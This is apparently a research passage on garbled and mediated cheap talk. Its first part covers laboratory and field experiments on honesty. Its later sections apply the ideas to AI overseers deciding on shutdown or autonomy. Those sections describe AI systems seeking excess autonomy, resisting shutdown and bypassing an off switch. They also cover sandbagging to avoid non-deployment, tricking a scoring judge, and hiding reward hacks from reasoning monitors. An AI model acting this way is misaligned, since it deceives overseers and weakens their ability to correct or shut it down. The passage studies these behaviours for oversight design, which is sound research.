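The theoretical results so far assume that both parties understand the garbling rule and respond to it optimally. In experiments, garbling usually makes senders more honest, but people achieve only part of the theoretical gain, and sometimes none.

### The pigeon game in the laboratory

Blume and colleagues ran what they believe was the first experiment to compare direct and mediated cheap talk. Their game works much like the messenger-pigeon example. The states s and t are equally likely, and the receiver chooses L, C or R. The payoffs are:

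| Receiver's action | Sender's payoff in s | Receiver's payoff in s | Sender's payoff in t | Receiver's payoff in t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 110 | 120 | 80 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 10 | 120 |
| R | 60 | 100 | 130 | 90 |

Without information, the receiver does best by choosing R, which gives each party 95 on average. The sender wants the receiver to know when the state is s but not when it is t, so direct talk again conveys nothing in equilibrium.

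The mediator passes on every "t" message but changes half of the "s" messages to "t". If senders are honest, a receiver who hears "s" knows the state is s and chooses L. A receiver who hears "t" believes the state is t with probability 2/3 and does best by choosing R. A sender in state t then gets 130 from honesty and 105 on average from claiming s. In state s, a sender gets 85 on average from honesty and 60 from claiming t.

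With honest senders, the mediator therefore raises the receiver's average payoff from 95 to 100 and the sender's from 95 to 107.5. A mediator who changed only 30% of the "s" messages could raise these averages to 102 and 112.5, but the receiver would then be indifferent between C and R after hearing "t".

The subjects were 456 students in Hong Kong. They kept the same role, sender or receiver, for 60 rounds and were randomly matched with partners. They knew the mediator's rule, and after each round they learned the state, the sender's message and the receiver's action.

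The experiment had five treatments, two with direct talk and three with the mediator. Direct talk and the mediator each had one treatment where messages were statements about the state ("s" or "t") and one where they were requests for an action ("L" or "R"). In the third mediator treatment, the sender reported a state and the mediator recommended an action. In the 2019 draft, the language made no difference to how subjects ended up playing, so the figures below combine the treatments and count "L" as "s" and "R" as "t".

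### More honesty, but less than the safe payoff

| | Direct talk, first 10 rounds | Direct talk, last 10 | Mediator, first 10 | Mediator, last 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senders in state t who say "t" | 39% | 12% | 79% | 75% |
| Senders in state t who say "s" | 61% | 88% | 21% | 25% |
| Receivers who choose L after "s" | 48% | 13% | 83% | 68% |
| Sender's average payoff | 80.5 | 80.9 | 89.2 | 85.8 |
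| Receiver's average payoff | 84.7 | 85.6 | 90.0 | 90.4 |

In direct talk, senders were at first more honest than in equilibrium, but by the last ten rounds they said "s" almost equally often in both states, and receivers had mostly learned to choose R whatever they heard. With the mediator, about three-quarters of senders in state t stayed honest throughout, and nearly all senders in state s were honest by the end.

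In the last ten rounds, senders and receivers each earned about 5 points more with the mediator than in direct talk. This was nearly all of the predicted gain for receivers, but less than half for senders.

But payoffs were well below the predictions both with and without the mediator. A receiver who ignored every message and always chose R would have earned 95 on average and at least 90 in every round. Receivers earned only 90.4 with the mediator and 85.6 without. If receivers had always chosen R, senders would also have averaged 95, so both would have done better without messages than they did with the mediator.

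Some receivers made a mistake that no belief about the senders could justify. When the mediator's message was "t", they chose C 23% of the time. The mediator changes half of the "s" messages to "t", so the receiver sees "t" in at least half of all cases of state s. The probability of state t after this message is therefore at most 2/3, but C is the best choice only when that probability is above 10/13, or about 77%.

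In direct talk, C can be a sensible response to "t". Blume and colleagues therefore suggest that about a fifth of the subjects played as if there were no mediator. This would also explain why some senders in state t kept claiming s. In their 2024 encyclopedia entry, Blume and colleagues describe a similar finding by Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), who let senders commit to a rule for their messages. More commitment led to more information, but some senders behaved as if they couldn't commit at all.

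The receivers' mistakes and the senders' lies reinforced each other. A sender in state t should have gained 25 points from honesty, but gained less than 5 because receivers so often responded to "t" with C. When a quarter of these senders claim s, the mediator's message "s" is right only about 80% of the time, and L is better than R only if it is right more than 82% of the time. At these averages, a receiver's best policy was to ignore the mediator, yet two-thirds of receivers trusted "s" and chose L.

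### When the choice of words matters

In the published 2023 version of their paper, Blume and colleagues dropped their earlier conclusion that language makes no difference. They found that mediation improved information sharing with several languages that fitted the mediator's rule, but not with one that didn't fit it.

They explain this with level-k reasoning, in which people start from the literal meaning of the messages and work out their best responses step by step. Suppose the mediator passed on every "s" and changed half of the "t" messages to "s". In theory, the parties could do just as well as before by swapping the meanings of the two words. But people who started from the literal meanings would not make that swap. If senders were honest, a receiver who heard "t" would be sure that the state was t and choose C. Senders in state t would therefore say "s", and the messages would convey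 nothing.

Several standard criteria for choosing between equilibria gave the wrong prediction for the language that didn't fit. A designer therefore has to consider what people would naturally say as well as their incentives. This is probably a problem for front-loading, the code for noisy channels in which almost every possible message means the state is low. A mediator who asks for the state in plain words and does the coding should be easier to use.

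### Randomised response in the laboratory

In randomised response, a die roll determines whether the respondent should answer a sensitive question or its opposite. Blume, Lai and Lim (2019) tested the method in *Eliciting private information with noise*, where they paid subjects for telling the truth. They set the reward too low to make honesty worthwhile under direct questioning, but high enough to do so with randomisation.

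Subjects were more truthful with randomisation, even when the truthful answer made them look worse, but they didn't become fully honest. Equilibria in which people tell the truth only some of the time fitted their behaviour better than fully honest equilibria did.

More truthful answers can still be less informative, because randomisation destroys information. In *Eliciting Private Information with Noise*, an earlier version of the paper, Blume, Lai and Lim (2013) predicted that randomisation would leave the interviewer at least as well informed as direct questions would. They found that it significantly reduced the information in the answers.

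This can happen in the earlier example, where 20% of people have the trait and four faces of the die lead to the sensitive question. If everyone follows the rules, an answer removes only 7% of the uncertainty (measured by entropy) about whether the respondent has the trait. A direct question would remove 14% even if only one in five people with the trait admitted it, as long as nobody else said "yes".

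Randomised response can also make people without the trait less willing to follow the rules, because they may fear that others will take a "yes" required by the die as an admission. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018), in *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*, found evidence of this fear in a series of nine experiments. In most, randomised response produced lower estimates of how common a behaviour was than direct questions did, and in several the estimates were also less accurate.

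### Reports about someone who might retaliate

A worker who wants to report a manager may worry about retaliation. In *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, Chassang and Zehnder (2024) compared direct questions with randomised response and with what they call hard garbling, in which the survey itself changes some answers, for example by recording a random share of "no complaint" answers as complaints. Workers who complain can then say that the survey changed their answer. The organisation knows what share of answers the survey changes, so it can still estimate how many workers really complained.

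In theory, randomised response does no better than direct questions here, because workers can ignore the die, while hard garbling helps because they can't undo it. In the laboratory, hard garbling produced more information than direct questions, but randomised response also worked better than predicted. Some subjects also made false accusations. In the 2019 draft of *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, subjects departed from equilibrium at first but moved towards it when they could learn from other people's data.

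Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, took hard garbling out of the laboratory, into phone surveys of workers at a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. Compared with direct questions, it raised the reporting rates as follows:

| | Direct questions | Increase with hard garbling | Resulting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 290% | 5.9% |
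| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 271% | 6.7% |
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 45% | 14.4% |

Outside the laboratory, nobody knows the true rates, so it is harder to tell how many of the additional reports were accurate. But the large increases in reporting suggest that workers understood the protection well enough to use it.

### A mediator between two rivals

Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested a mediator between two players who had to divide 100 points. Each player was either strong or weak, and only that player knew which. If they fought, only 70 points were left. A strong player took all 70 against a weak one, while two players of equal strength got 35 each.

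When the players talked directly, each sent the other a message ("strong", "weak" or silence), and then each demanded 30, 50 or 70 points or walked out. With a mediator, they sent their messages to the mediator in confidence, and the mediator either recommended a division or refused to mediate. The players fought if the mediator refused or if either player rejected the recommendation.

The mediator was a computer running the program that can produce the most peace, which comes from a model by Hörner, Morelli and Squintani. When half of all players are strong, it works like this:

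| Players' reports | Mediator's response |
|---|---|
| Both weak | 50 each |
| One strong, one weak | 70 to the strong player and 30 to the weak one with probability 5/8, otherwise 50 each |
| Both strong | 50 each with probability 1/2, otherwise refuse to mediate |

The refusals give weak players a reason not to claim to be strong. Because the mediator sometimes recommends 50 each to a strong and a weak player, a strong player who gets this recommendation can't be sure that the opponent is weak. If everyone is honest and accepts the recommendations, 87.5% of disputes end peacefully. When only a third of players are strong, the best program is different and can resolve 77.8% of disputes peacefully.

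The experiment had 144 subjects, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College. In one treatment, subjects took turns as the mediator, without announcing a rule. The mediator earned 60 points if both players accepted the recommendation, 20 if either rejected it and 40 for refusing to mediate.

| | Direct talk | Human mediator | Computer mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak players who admit it, half of players strong | 31% | 38% | 57% |
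| Weak players who admit it, a third strong | 30% | 49% | 64% |
| Peaceful outcomes, half strong | 57% | 50% | 55% |
| Peaceful outcomes, a third strong | 49% | 40% | 46% |

Weak players were about twice as likely to admit their weakness to the computer mediator as to their opponent, but peace was no more frequent than with direct talk. Human mediators also made weak players more honest than direct talk did, but led to peace least often.

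When half of the players were strong, the computer's plan failed for two main reasons. Many weak players still claimed to be strong, so the mediator had to refuse more often. And strong players who had been honest rejected more than a third of the offers of 50.

### How a few lies undo the best equilibrium

If everyone is honest, a strong player who gets an offer of 50 faces a strong opponent with probability 4/7. Fighting would then give (4/7) · 35 + (3/7) · 70 = 50 on average, the same as accepting. Weak players are also indifferent between being honest and claiming to be strong, since both give them 43.75 on average.

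Now suppose that a tenth of weak players claim to be strong. A strong player who is offered 50 is then slightly more likely to be facing a weak opponent, and fighting gives 50.3 on average. All strong players therefore have a small incentive to reject the offer. Once they expect other strong players to reject 50, the incentive becomes much larger, because the offer can then succeed only against a weak opponent, from whom a strong player could take 70.

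The lies alone would reduce the rate of peaceful outcomes only from 87.5% to 85%, but the rate falls to 53% if strong players respond by rejecting every offer of 50.

Casella and colleagues proved that when the best program has to hide the opponent's strength, any departure from full honesty will lead honest strong players to reject an equal split. Even if everyone is honest, there is a second equilibrium in which strong players always reject an equal split.

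Strong players accepted nearly 60% of the offers of 50, although they would accept none in any equilibrium with some lying. But only 5 of the 72 subjects in these sessions were always honest and always accepted 50 when strong. Casella and colleagues point out that most departures from the best response reduced the subject's payoff very little, so subjects had little reason to change their behaviour, even though the departures led to many more fights.

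When only a third of players are strong, the mediator doesn't hide the opponent's strength, and a few lies don't cause a sudden collapse. Peace was still much less common than predicted, partly because strong players often claimed to be weak or stayed silent and then rejected what the mediator offered. Doing so didn't lower their average payoff. Against an honest weak opponent who accepted 30, they would get 70 whether they agreed or fought, and against an honest strong one they would fight anyway.

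### How much of the gain people capture

A mediator can make the plan more robust by giving up some of the theoretical gain. When half of all players are strong, the mediator could always recommend 70 for a strong player and 30 for a weak opponent, and recommend 50 each for one in five of the pairs where both claim to be strong. In theory, 80% of disputes would then end peacefully, instead of 87.5%. But an honest strong player who was offered 50 would know that the opponent had also claimed to be strong. Even if a tenth of weak players lied, fighting would give the strong player only about 38 on average, so the strong player would still accept. Casella and colleagues derived this program but didn't include it in their experiment.

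None of these experiments used the standard model, where even the best mediator removes at most a quarter of the receiver's loss and usually much less. In the experiment by Blume and colleagues, receivers with a mediator earned almost 10 points less than predicted, a shortfall about twice the gain the mediator was predicted to add. Mistakes that large would probably cancel the mediator's gain in the standard model at most biases. Garbling seems more promising when direct questions get very few honest answers and people need to understand only that the garbling protects them, as in the harassment survey.

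## Garbled or mediated AI reports in a shutdown decision

An AI system may have information about itself that its overseer lacks, such as whether it has a fault or how well it can handle a task. If it also seeks more autonomy than the overseer would grant, the overseer is in the receiver's position. The standard model can only illustrate what garbling would do in that case, because a real AI system's bias isn't a known number and its preferences may not have the shape the model assumes.

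Let the state θ be the right degree of autonomy for the system, where 0 means shutdown and 1 means acting without supervision. The AI observes θ, and its training has led it to pursue autonomy of θ + b. The overseer sets the autonomy after hearing a report.

### What an alarm would mean

A danger report is one in which the AI reports a state in the lowest interval, and a reassuring report is one in which it reports any higher state. Under the optimal rule, the mediator passes on every danger report as an alarm, but also turns some reassuring reports into alarms. The overseer can't tell the two kinds of alarm apart, so it responds to both in the same way.

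| Bias b | AI sends a danger report when θ is below | Right autonomy in those cases, on average | Autonomy after an alarm | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.10 | 16% |
| 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.20 | 20% |
| 0.30 | 0.133 | 0.067 | 0.30 | 47% |
| 0.40 | 0.067 | 0.033 | 0.40 | 73% |

Systems send danger reports only if the response is milder than the danger warrants. At a bias of 0.3, a system that sends a danger report should on average have an autonomy of 0.067, but it gets 0.30. This is still better than direct talk, which conveys no information at this bias and leaves every system at 0.5.

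At a bias of 0.2, the most dangerous systems get more autonomy with the mediator than without it. In direct talk, the AI admits when the state is below 0.1, and the overseer grants autonomy of 0.05. With the mediator, the AI admits when the state is below 0.2, and the overseer grants 0.20. The mediator lowers the average squared error because systems between 0.1 and 0.2 no longer get 0.55, but an overseer who worries mainly about the worst tenth of cases would prefer direct talk.

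A rule that minimises the average squared error always gives the sender in state 0 the action with the highest payoff for that sender. In a shutdown decision, state 0 means that the system should be switched off. The system then gets exactly the level of autonomy that maximises its payoff, so such a rule never leads to a complete shutdown.

### When a missed danger costs more than a false alarm

Under squared error, giving the AI 0.2 too much autonomy is exactly as bad as giving it 0.2 too little. Suppose instead that the overseer multiplies the squared error by nine when the AI gets too much autonomy. If the overseer knows only that θ lies in some interval, the best response is then a quarter of the way up the interval, not the midpoint. Without a report, the overseer chooses 0.25.

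This caution makes the AI less willing to report danger. With direct talk and a bias of 0.1, it now reports danger only in states below 0.05, compared with 0.3 before. Direct talk stops conveying any information once the bias reaches 1/8, instead of 1/4.

Garbling can still restore some communication, but the gain is small. At a bias of 0.2, one workable rule has the AI send a danger report when θ is below 0.04, and the mediator turn 32% of reassuring reports into alarms. The overseer responds to an alarm with 0.20 and to reassurance with 0.28. A system at 0.04 wants 0.24, halfway between the two, so it's willing to be honest. But 88% of the alarms are false, and the overseer's weighted loss falls by only 2.4%, from 0.1875 to 0.1830. With ordinary squared errors, the best mediator reduces the loss at this bias by 12%. (The bound of b(1 − b)/3 assumes squared errors, so a better rule than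 this one may exist.)

An overseer who fears missed danger this much already restricts every system tightly, and the reports barely change that. Tests or inspections that the AI can't influence would probably help such an overseer more than a better-designed reporting channel.

### Shutdown as a yes-or-no choice

If the overseer can only shut the system down or leave it running, and has no private evidence, the result for two actions applies and garbling the AI's reports cannot help. Garbling could help if the overseer also has intermediate options, such as pausing the system, removing some of its tools or requiring approval for each step.

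Myerson's pigeon game shows why a restricted mode between full operation and shutdown matters. Suppose an AI is either sound (state A) or faulty (state B), and the overseer can choose full operation (X), the restricted mode (Y) or shutdown (Z). The pigeon is an all-clear from the AI. If half of the all-clears get lost, the overseer responds to a missing one by restricting the AI instead of shutting it down. Faulty systems are then willing to stay silent, but half of the sound systems are restricted too. Without the restricted mode, a faulty system would always prefer to send the all-clear, however unreliable the channel.

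The example depends on the faulty system preferring restriction to full operation, perhaps because it would otherwise botch a task it cares about. If an AI wants as much autonomy as possible in every state, garbling can't make it report a fault, for the same reason that a mediator can't help when every survey respondent wants to seem as innocent as possible.

Which kind of AI is more likely is an important open question. A common argument in AI safety is that a system with almost any goal will resist shutdown, because it can't pursue the goal once it's off. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". This gives the AI a reason to avoid shutdown in every state, but it doesn't imply that the AI always prefers full autonomy to restriction. The pigeon game only needs the preference between autonomy and restriction to depend on the state.

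### Letting the AI set its own autonomy

Under delegation, the overseer would let the AI choose how much autonomy it has, perhaps up to a cap. In the standard model with a bias of 0.1, the overseer's loss under the best cap is less than a third of the loss under the best mediator.

In the model, when the AI ought to be shut down (state 0), letting it choose its own autonomy is no worse than using the mediator. The AI would not shut itself down, but it would choose an autonomy of 0.10, which is also what it gets after an alarm.

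The stronger objection is that the overseer may be wrong about the bias. Suppose the overseer prepares for a bias of 0.1 but the real bias is 0.5:

| Arrangement designed for a bias of 0.1 | Overseer's expected loss if the bias is 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Ignore the AI and choose 0.5 | 0.083 |
| Follow the mediator's recommendations | 0.110 |
| Let the AI choose up to 0.9 | 0.142 |
| Let the AI choose freely | 0.250 |

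With the mediator, this AI sends the most reassuring report in every state. The overseer then gives nearly all systems an autonomy level of 0.66, which is too high on average but limits the damage. An overseer who has kept the decision can also stop following the recommendations once something looks wrong. Taking autonomy back from a system that has been setting its own level may be harder.

### An AI with the same goals as its overseer

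Even an unbiased AI may bypass its off switch, because it knows something the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models this case. A human and an AI assistant each observe part of the situation and have the same payoff. The AI can take an action immediately, shut itself down, or wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the AI off.

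In the original off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, the human knows everything the AI knows, so the AI can always leave the decision to a rational human. Garber and colleagues show that this no longer holds when the AI has private information.

In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. The AI has a piece of code that is either legacy code, made for version 1.0, or modern code, made for version 2.0, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code gives 0, and running it gives:

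| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, the human learns nothing about the code. On version 1.0 the average payoff from running it is −1, so the human switches the AI off. On version 2.0 the average is 2, so the human lets it run. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

They do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits for approval when the code is modern. The human then knows that the code is modern whenever the AI asks, and allows it only on version 2.0. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So under the best policy, the AI bypasses the off switch half the time, even though it wants exactly what the human wants.

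Communication solves the problem in this example. If the AI can tell the human which kind of code it has, the human runs the code only on the right version, for a payoff of 2, and the AI can always wait.

Garbling brings the problem back. Suppose the channel swaps the two reports with probability q. For small q, the human still does best by believing the report, and the payoff from always waiting is 2 − 3.5q. When q is above 1/14, or about 7%, this payoff is below 1.75, and the AI does better by running legacy code without asking. Noise that makes a biased AI more honest can therefore make an unbiased one defer less, so an overseer who doesn't know whether the AI is biased can't assume that some garbling is harmless.

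### Why a few more messages can reduce deference

In this model, giving the AI more possible messages never lowers the best achievable payoff, since the two parties can always ignore the extra ones. But it can make the AI defer less. Garber and colleagues prove this with an example in which the AI observes A1, A2 or A3 and the human observes one of B1 to B4, each equally likely. In one version, the payoffs from taking the action are:

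| | A1 (25%) | A2 (25%) | A3 (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 20 | −40 | −2 |
| B2 | −40 | 20 | −2 |
| B3 | −40 | −40 | 3 |
| B4 | 40 | 40 | 20 |

(With the payoffs as Garber and colleagues print them, the policy that defers less only ties with one that always defers. Raising the payoff for A3 and B3 from 2 to 3, as here, breaks the tie.)

| Messages the AI can choose from | Best policy for the AI | How often it defers | Expected payoff |
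|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always wait | 100% | 7.5 |
| 2 | Report A1 or A2 and wait; act at once in A3 | 50% | 9.875 |
| 3 | Report everything and wait | 100% | 10.375 |

With only one message, the human learns nothing and allows the action only in B4. With two, the AI uses them to separate A1 from A2, because confusing those states lowers the payoff a lot. This leaves no separate message for A3. If A3 shared a message with A2, the human would allow the action in B2 and B4, and the average payoff in A3 would be 4.5, which is less than the 4.75 from acting without asking. With three messages, the AI can report A3 too, and the human can make every decision.

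Garber and colleagues can make deference as rare as they like in the two-message case by making A1 and A2 rarer. Giving the human better evidence can also make the AI defer less often. In a variant of the file example with three versions of the operating system, the AI always waits if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If the human sees the whole number, the AI runs one of the two kinds of code without asking, and the payoff rises from 1 to 1.33.

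Although these policies maximise the shared payoff, Garber and colleagues argue that an AI that avoids shutdown to do so could still be a concern, because the payoff function may leave out some of what people care about. They leave open how often examples like theirs arise in practice. Their model assumes a single round, a rational human and no penalty for asking.

### If the overseer misjudges the bias

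When the AI does have a bias, garbling works only if the rule suits the size of that bias. Under the optimal rule for a bias of 0.1, the overseer grants autonomy of 0.10, 0.18 or 0.66. An AI with bias b wants autonomy of b in state 0. If b is above 0.14, it is closer to 0.18 than to 0.10, so the AI never sends a danger report. The only danger reports left are the one in 126 that the mediator creates.

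The overseer could notice this over many similar decisions. In 100 reports, they would expect about five alarms and see about one. But fewer alarms could also mean that the systems are safer than the overseer assumed, and an overseer who makes only one shutdown decision can't check how often alarms occur.

Overestimating the bias also increases the overseer's loss. If the AI has no bias, it could report θ, and the overseer would lose nothing. If the overseer instead used the rule for a bias of 0.1, the loss would be about 0.024, mostly because that rule allows only three responses.

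Developers retrain their models often, and a model may behave differently from one task to another. A measurement of the AI's bias could be wrong after an update, so the overseer would have to repeat it and adjust the rule each time. Measuring the bias is also difficult, because an AI that gains from a milder response to alarms would have an incentive to make the overseer overestimate its bias in some ranges and underestimate it in others.

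### Keeping the raw report out of reach

The overseer must also have no other way to find out what the AI reported. This condition is hard to meet, because overseers normally record an AI's outputs and read them when something looks wrong, as they would after an alarm about a powerful system. A program could garble the report and then delete the original, but the overseer might need the original to investigate an accident.

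Asking twice would also undo much of the garbling. At a bias of 0.3, the mediator turns 13.5% of reassuring reports into alarms. If it made a new random draw for each question, fewer than 2% of the systems that sent reassuring reports would produce two false alarms. When both answers were alarms, they would be false 11% of the time instead of 47%, and the overseer would respond with 0.12 instead of 0.30. A system in a state just below 0.133 wants a response of about 0.43, so it would rather send a reassuring report. The mediator therefore has to make one draw for each situation and reuse it, even when the overseer asks several copies of the same AI.

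The AI might complain too. A system that sent a reassuring report and then had its autonomy cut to 0.30 would know that the mediator had changed the report. The overseer would have good reason to believe its complaint, because a system that had actually reported danger would prefer 0.30 to the 0.567 it could get by complaining. But if the overseer acted on complaints, a danger report without a complaint would prove danger. The overseer would then cut autonomy to 0.067, and systems would stop reporting danger. To keep receiving danger reports, the overseer has to ignore truthful complaints from almost half of the systems it restricts.

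The overseer can also get information from the AI's written reasoning. Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers monitor these for signs of misbehaviour. The overseer may not need a report at all if the reasoning shows what the AI knows. Even if it shows only what the AI chose to report, the overseer can identify every false alarm, because the AI did not choose to send it.

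### How language models report when they have a bias

Equilibrium theory assumes that the sender understands the rule and responds to it in its own interest. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight language models in direct talk, and the models mostly announced θ + b instead. Telling them to be honest rather than to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

At a bias of 0.12, the models' messages carried about 4.5 times as much information about the state as the best equilibrium allows, measured by normalised mutual information and excluding one model that often broke the required format. If the overseer can subtract a sender's markup, garbling its messages would only destroy information.

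Some of the models could be strategically vague. When the prompt gave the number of intervals in the best equilibrium, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%. The four models without extended reasoning never did. Stronger models now exist, and they can probably work out the equilibrium at least as well as the best models tested.

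But vagueness would not have helped the sender. The receiver in the experiment was a statistical program fitted to each model's own messages, so it would have learned to correct for any fixed exaggeration. Against such a receiver, a sender that reveals everything loses b², and one that uses the equilibrium intervals loses more. Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out that their results don't show what the models would do when vagueness helps the sender. They also cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan (2024), in which senders trained by reinforcement learning to play the Crawford–Sobel game tended to convey less information as their bias grew. Models trained on the consequences of their reports may therefore behave more as the theory predicts than models that are only told the payoffs in a prompt.

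A separate problem is whether the AI understands the garbling rule. Hasani Balyani and colleagues asked the models, outside the game, which action each party would like best. The reasoning models got both answers right 91% of the time, and the other models 65%. A garbling rule is harder to understand than these questions, and the AI also has to believe that the overseer will follow it. About a fifth of the human subjects in Blume and colleagues' experiment seemed to play as if there were no mediator.

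Overseers can also make the opposite mistake and take messages too literally. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) describes earlier findings that receivers often trust a sender too much even when they know its incentives. In the example with a bias of 0.3, an overseer who believed every alarm would respond with 0.067 instead of 0.30. The AI would then have as much reason to hide danger as it had without the garbling.

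### Reports that carry no penalty

A more direct way to encourage honesty is to stop punishing admissions. OpenAI researchers have trained models to write a "confession" after completing a task. As Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, a model earns a reward for an honest confession and keeps whatever reward it got for the task, even if it cheated.

The judge that rewards confessions can make mistakes too, so a model might learn to fool it. Barak and colleagues argue that fooling the judge is usually harder than confessing. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests. Cheating then has the higher expected reward on the task. Suppose also that denying the cheating would fool the judge half the time. Confessing has a higher expected reward than denial if the model can show how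 it tricked the tests and the judge accepts this more than half the time.

The test used a weak judge and a task that required sentences of set lengths. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence to make the judge think it had 12 words. As training went on, the judge got worse at spotting such failures in the answers, but the confessions became more accurate until almost all of them were right.

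Confession training also made models more likely to admit bad behaviour in most of the other tests. One exception, especially relevant to shutdown, was a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. After training, the share of full confessions seemed to fall. Barak and colleagues found that most of these cases were borderline, because the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it did so to stay below the threshold.

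A model loses nothing by confessing, because nobody uses the confession against it. By contrast, a danger report is useful to an overseer only if it leads to less autonomy for the model, so garbling reduces the model's loss but can't eliminate it. If training has made honesty a habit, a model might keep reporting honestly even when its reports can lead to shutdown. But later training that rewards the model for keeping its autonomy could weaken the habit.

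Penalizing a model for what it discloses can teach it to hide things. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any product, that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Signs of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, rose by 26%, but words related to hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning. The share of hacks the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

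If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, while those the model mentioned fell by only about 10%. The pressure mostly changed what the overseer could see. This fits the idea that a sender reports less when honesty is penalised, although the model may have learned which words to avoid without working out what an overseer would do. Either way, the same could happen to danger reports if training penalised them, and garbling the reports afterwards would not recover the missing ones.

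### How to test a garbled channel

The benchmark by Hasani Balyani and colleagues covers only direct talk. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) noted that research on language models had rarely explored information design, the study of how to structure what one party learns from another. A direct test of a garbled channel could build on the Hasani Balyani benchmark.

A bias of 0.3 would be a good choice, because the theory predicts a clear difference there. The AI would learn θ and send either a danger report or a reassuring one. The overseer could be a program that responds optimally to the reports it has seen so far. Both would keep learning, so that the AI could gain from exaggeration until the overseer caught up. The experiment would need at least three conditions:

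| Condition | Predicted loss for the overseer |
|---|---|
| Direct talk | 0.083 |
| 13.5% of reassuring reports become alarms | 0.070 |
| The same, but the overseer sees which alarms are false | 0.083 |

The third condition, in which the overseer can recognise false alarms, tests whether the overseer's doubt keeps the AI honest. If the AI is just as honest in this condition, something else is keeping it honest.

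About 500 reports per condition would give 80% power to detect the difference between 0.083 and 0.070 at the 5% level. At a bias of 0.1, where the best mediator reduces the loss only from 0.0308 to 0.0300, the same power would require about 34,000 per condition. The experimenters would also have to check that direct talk stops conveying information once the AI has been trained, because garbling cannot improve on direct talk if the AI still announces θ + b.

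If garbling helps, the experimenters could next relax the assumptions one at a time, by raising the AI's bias to 0.4 without telling the overseer, letting the AI complain about false alarms, or letting the overseer read the AI's reasoning. They should also test an unbiased AI that can act without permission, to see whether garbling makes it bypass the overseer.
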